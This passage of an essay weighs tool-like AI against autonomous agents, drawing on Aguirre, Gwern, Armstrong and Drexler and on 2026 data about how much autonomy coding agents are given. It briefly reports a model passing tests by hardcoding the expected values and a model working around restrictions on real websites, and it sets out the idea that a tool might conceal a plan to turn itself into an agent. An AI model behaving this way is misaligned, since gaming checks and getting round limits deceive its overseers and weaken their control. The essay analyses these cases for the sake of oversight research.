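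Other parts of the essay suggest that this is likely. Aguirre writes that developers can turn language models into agents with wrappers, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and carry out its replies. Tallinn described much the same thing to Karnofsky in 2011. Aguirre gives a 90% chance that human-level agency will come from adding known techniques to current ones. If wrappers are easy to write, every expert-level general model is already in the triple intersection by Aguirre's test. This leaves almost no room for the smart, general and passive "oracles" from which he expects huge benefits.

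He suggests training models to plan poorly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would help, but could make the tool much less useful, since Karnofsky wanted one precisely for advice about what to do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also cut off a customer who builds an unsafe agent around it. Nobody can do this once the model's weights are public, and Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models.

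Aguirre's guarantees depend on methods that mostly do not exist yet. He puts much of his hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark and others have worked on applying this to AI, and *Provably safe systems* (2023) argued that it would soon be feasible even for AGI. Aguirre is more cautious, saying that engineers can now verify simple properties of quite short programs, and that better proof-writing AI could extend this to wrappers around AI models and perhaps to the models themselves. He calls this a very ambitious programme, and he regards general AI systems made by current methods as unpredictable even in principle.

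Wrappers look like the most promising place to start. Engineers might prove that a coding agent cannot write files outside one folder, or that its off-switch always works. But to prove that the code in the folder is harmless, they would first need a mathematical definition of harm. For everything they cannot prove, the number has to come from testing, and small error rates add up over a long job. Aguirre points out that if each step of a 20-step task is 97% reliable, the task succeeds only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). For even odds over 1,000 steps, each step would have to be about 99.93% reliable.

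The composite system comes closer to what Aguirre forbids than anything else he allows. It is highly general and highly capable by design, so only human oversight keeps it from having all three properties. Modularity alone doesn't prevent this, because many ordinary agents are modular too. Aguirre also uses the term "composite systems" for models that developers have equipped with software tools, and one of his examples is OpenAI's agent Operator.

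Oversight can also fade while the software stays the same. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI system keeps giving good advice, and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". By then the composite would in effect be autonomous.

His method of counting computation gives some protection against this. The count includes the computation behind all the earlier AI outputs that contributed to a result, but stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Without any such changes, a composite running at the speed limit would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, and would then have to stop. It could continue if people kept substantially revising its assignments, though a click of approval presumably would not count. The protection is much weaker for slower systems, because one running at a hundredth of the speed limit could go on for more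 than 30 years before reaching the same total.

### Aguirre's later essays

In November 2025 Aguirre published *Control Inversion*, a longer argument about control. He defined meaningful human control by five requirements: people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. This standard is fuller than the one in *Keep the Future Human*, which gave a proven off-switch as an example of a guarantee. He argued that people could not control a superintelligence in this way, even if it shared their goals perfectly, because it would be too fast and its thinking too complex.

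Aguirre compares the human in charge to a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the company's speed. While this executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff get through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic found the comparison quite persuasive in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), explaining that even well-meaning staff would find ways to work around somebody so slow. The analogy is about superintelligence, but the supervisors of a fast composite system would face a milder version of the same problem.

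*Control Inversion* contains no policy proposals. Aguirre concedes in it that formal verification might in theory lead to a controlled superintelligence, but only after the field almost completely reverses its current priorities. He doesn't withdraw his hope of proving things about simpler tools.

Aguirre returned to the question of what to build in a newer essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, which he discussed in a May 2026 podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026). According to the institute, he argues there for "purpose-built" tools under meaningful human control, with liability, limits on access and external guardrails. Regulators could classify a purpose-built tool more easily than a general model inside a narrow product, and limits on access would make it harder for customers to turn a passive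 model into an agent.

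## Whether tools can compete with agents

Aguirre wants laws because he expects companies to build agents if nobody stops them. The best-known argument for that expectation is Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which its pseudonymous author has since extended. Gwern uses "tool" roughly as Karnofsky did. He argues for two independent claims, that agents get more done than tools because they don't wait for people, and that acting makes agents more intelligent.

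### Waiting for a person

Amdahl's law gives how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up. If that part takes a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. However large s gets, this overall speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − f).

Suppose a job takes eight hours, four of machine work and four of human review. Then f is 0.5, so improving the machine can at most double output.

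| Speed of the machine's part | Time with review | Output compared with the start | Further gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8 hours | 1× | 2× |
| 10× | 4.4 hours | 1.82× | 11× |
| 100× | 4.04 hours | 1.98× | 101× |

The last column matters most for Gwern's argument. At the start, an owner who drops the review doubles output. Once the machine is 100 times faster, dropping the same review multiplies output by 101, so the owner may well accept an agent that makes somewhat worse decisions. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where no firm can stay profitable if it has many people approving trades.

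The calculation treats the length of the review as fixed, but it can be shortened. Reviewers can check a sample, use other AI systems to find the parts that need attention, or approve a plan once instead of each step. If review takes only 1% of the total time, the ceiling rises from 2 to 100, but people then see much less of what the machine does.

Gwern adds that human reviewers eventually make the results worse. His example is "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. He writes that by about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Human judgement may stay useful for longer where the goal is less clear than winning at chess. In deciding whether to close a factory, for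 example, part of the problem is to settle what the owners want.

Gwern also questions whether Google Maps is a tool at all. Drivers follow its routes, their driving changes the traffic, and Google presumably keeps testing changes to the product to increase its use. He calls it a "secret agent". The label fairly describes the whole business, but it fits the route planner Karnofsky had in mind less well.

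YouTube is a better example for Gwern's argument. Its recommender used to predict the next video, but YouTube replaced it with a system trained by reinforcement learning, which takes into account how a recommendation affects later viewing. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". The new system still only suggests videos, and people choose which to click. But its developers optimise it for actual results, and Drexler showed that this kind of scoring can reward manipulation.

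### Acting in order to think

Gwern's less familiar argument is about intelligence. A system can choose which parts of a question to spend computation on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from, and which network designs to try. If it chooses well, it will give better answers, even if it only answers questions.

Gwern illustrates this with active learning, in which a system picks the examples that people label for it. Suppose the system must find the temperature at which a seal fails, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tests random temperatures, the remaining uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tests, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 tests. If it chooses the temperatures, it can test the midpoint, learn which half contains the threshold, and repeat with that half. Each test halves the uncertainty, so about ten tests are enough, since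 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern takes this result from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles.

Real problems rarely have such a sharp threshold or such reliable labels, so the gain is usually smaller. The example also shows the value of choosing a test, which is separate from running it. The system could name the next temperature and a technician could run the test, much as Karnofsky's tool could propose collecting more data.

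Gwern's notion of agency is broad enough to include attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that determine how much weight each piece of the input gets. Nearly every language model has these, including models that only answer questions. If attention counts as agency, agents have already outcompeted tools, but we learn little from that about whether a system needs permission to send emails or move money.

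His stronger examples involve learning from consequences. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system could hardly learn to grip by studying that collection alone. It has to try a movement, see what happens, and try a better one. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

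Developers can train a system as an agent and use it as a tool. AlphaGo practised in a simulation, and a person placed its stones on the board in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Separating training from use is harder when no good simulation exists, because the system has to practise in the real world, where its mistakes can do harm.

### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so every way a tool can behave is also open to an agent, and the agent's best possible score is at least as high as the tool's. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it works for long enough to make up for what it loses by experimenting.

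The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Training produces some member of A, seldom the best one, and A includes all the harmful behaviour that T excludes. The proof also does not address safety unless the score includes the harm from accidents.

Suppose a tool earns its owner 100, while an agent earns 110 but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs 2,000. The expected cost of the accident is 20, so the agent is worth 90 overall. A company that pays for the whole accident should choose the tool. If it pays only a tenth of the cost and strangers pay the rest, the agent is worth 108 to the company, which will choose the agent. Competition therefore favours agents partly because of who pays for accidents, which Aguirre's liability rules would change.

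### When the best plan is to build an agent

Gwern's title refers to pressure on the people who build and buy AI. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues instead from the plans that a tool would produce. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most capable, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool so often that it is in charge anyway.

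A commenter objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan that makes it an agent. He granted that he had shown this only for a toy case, and that the real question was how far it generalises.

A mild version seems ordinary. If a company asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to answer customers' emails, it may well suggest connecting a chatbot to the inbox. The company can refuse, provided it understands what the plan involves. Armstrong also suggested that a tool might conceal such a plan, but to do that it would need preferences about what happens after it answers, which Karnofsky's tool doesn't have.

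### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler had argued that AGI agents offer no compelling value, and he addressed competitive pressure separately. He agreed that in missile defence or financial trading, anyone who refuses to let AI act directly may lose. He thought strategy was different because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may not be sure what they want. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options. People could deliberate over a plan that machines then carry out at full speed, just as US planners have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that provides for very fast strikes.

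This answers the simple version of the bottleneck argument. If people spend one hour approving a strategy and machines then work on it for 99 hours, removing the approval step raises output by about 1%. But if the machines become 100 times faster, they finish in just under an hour, and removing the approval step slightly more than doubles output. As machines get faster, approval remains a small share of the total time only if each approval covers more work.

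Drexler also allowed that a leader under time pressure could scan a list of presumably excellent options and choose by gut feeling. That would be fast enough, but it gives the leader little control when the AI wrote the list. Drexler expected senior decision makers to keep their authority because they would want to, which is plausible for generals and chief executives but less so for junior staff who approve hundreds of items a day. Gwern describes similar pressure on the people overseeing American military drones, whom he saw turning into rubber stamps.

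### How much of the intelligence comes from prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. He thinks training a model to predict static data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, because a system that has to act and wait for a reward learns from far fewer examples. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation for models like GPT-3.5 went into the next-word predictor. Developers then added a light adapter to turn this "intelligence forklift" into a chatbot.

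Gwern partly agrees, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". They differ over what happens after the model has learned to predict. A small share of the computation can still make a large difference to what a system can do, as self-play did for AlphaGo.

Developers have also relied more on reinforcement learning since GPT-3.5. OpenAI used it to train o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, and companies now apply it to programming tasks in which a model edits files and runs tests. This kind of training can reward unwanted behavior. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed a test by writing code that just returned the expected value. Neither its developers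 nor its users wanted this. The page argues that models become more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Cheating on tests is weak evidence of lasting goals, but it shows that training for results can produce initiative that nobody requested.

Barak's figure has mixed implications for tools. If most of the intelligence is in a predictor that takes no actions, developers can leave out the part that acts, as Karnofsky hoped. But, as Tallinn had warned, other people can easily add that part if it needs only a thousandth of the computation.

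### What developers and users do now

Agents have spread fastest in software. A pull request on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, is a proposed change to a project that somebody can review before it is added. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September, when there were 110 million of them. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes a developer who types a short instruction and walks away until the finished change arrives for review.

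The agent acts freely while it writes the code, but the pull request then works much like Karnofsky's display step. The same figures imply that total pull requests more than doubled in six months. Reviewers can hardly have doubled their hours, so they must be spending less time on each change, leaving more changes waiting, or having machines do some of the reviewing.

People are still closely involved in the work of the leading laboratories. AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

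DeepMind has nevertheless begun to use agents in the way Gwern's second argument predicts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents control part of the laboratory's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. DeepMind has not said how large that part is. The effect on progress is also unclear. In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

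The best measurements of what users permit come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default requires a user to approve each action. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an Anthropic study in which experienced users increasingly let the agent run without any manual approval. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic concluded that users still give models less freedom than the models can handle. The shift away from manual approval is the gradual relaxation of review that Karnofsky described in 2012, except that each user decides when to trust the agent.

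Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes close to testing Drexler's division between strategy and tactics. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

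People also seem to contribute more than they do in advanced chess. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, even after adjusting for the kind and value of the work. A Claude model made all these judgements by reading transcripts, so the exact numbers are uncertain. More importantly, the study leaves out sessions with no human participant, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so the true human share of planning is probably lower.

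Developers sometimes take back freedom they have given their models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Limiting evaluations, however, costs a company much less than limiting a product that customers pay for.

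### Markets and laws

On this evidence, the market does not limit AI to the kind of tool Karnofsky described. Companies sell agents because customers want finished work, and customers give the agents more freedom as they come to trust them. People still choose the tasks and often review the final work, largely because their judgement still improves the result. If their judgement stops improving it, competition will give companies a reason to remove people from these roles.

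Gwern's essay doesn't settle the separate question of whether a law could keep people in control. He allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is not an inevitable result of its capability, and that developers can choose how much to give it. If so, lawmakers can regulate that choice.

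Drexler points out that human oversight is already part of the task in medicine, because law, regulation and institutional rules require it for experiments on living subjects and for clinical treatment. A drug company gains little by skipping a trial if it then can't sell the drug.

Such rules are much harder to maintain between rivals who answer to no common authority. Karnofsky's hope that security measures could stop a race for power faced the same difficulty. Gwern thought military competition with Russia and China would push the United States towards fully autonomous drones, whatever the Pentagon promised. He writes that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards.

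Even where a law applies, requiring a signature is easier than making the signer pay attention. Regulators could test reviewers' attention by mixing deliberately bad proposals with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones the reviewers reject. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags.
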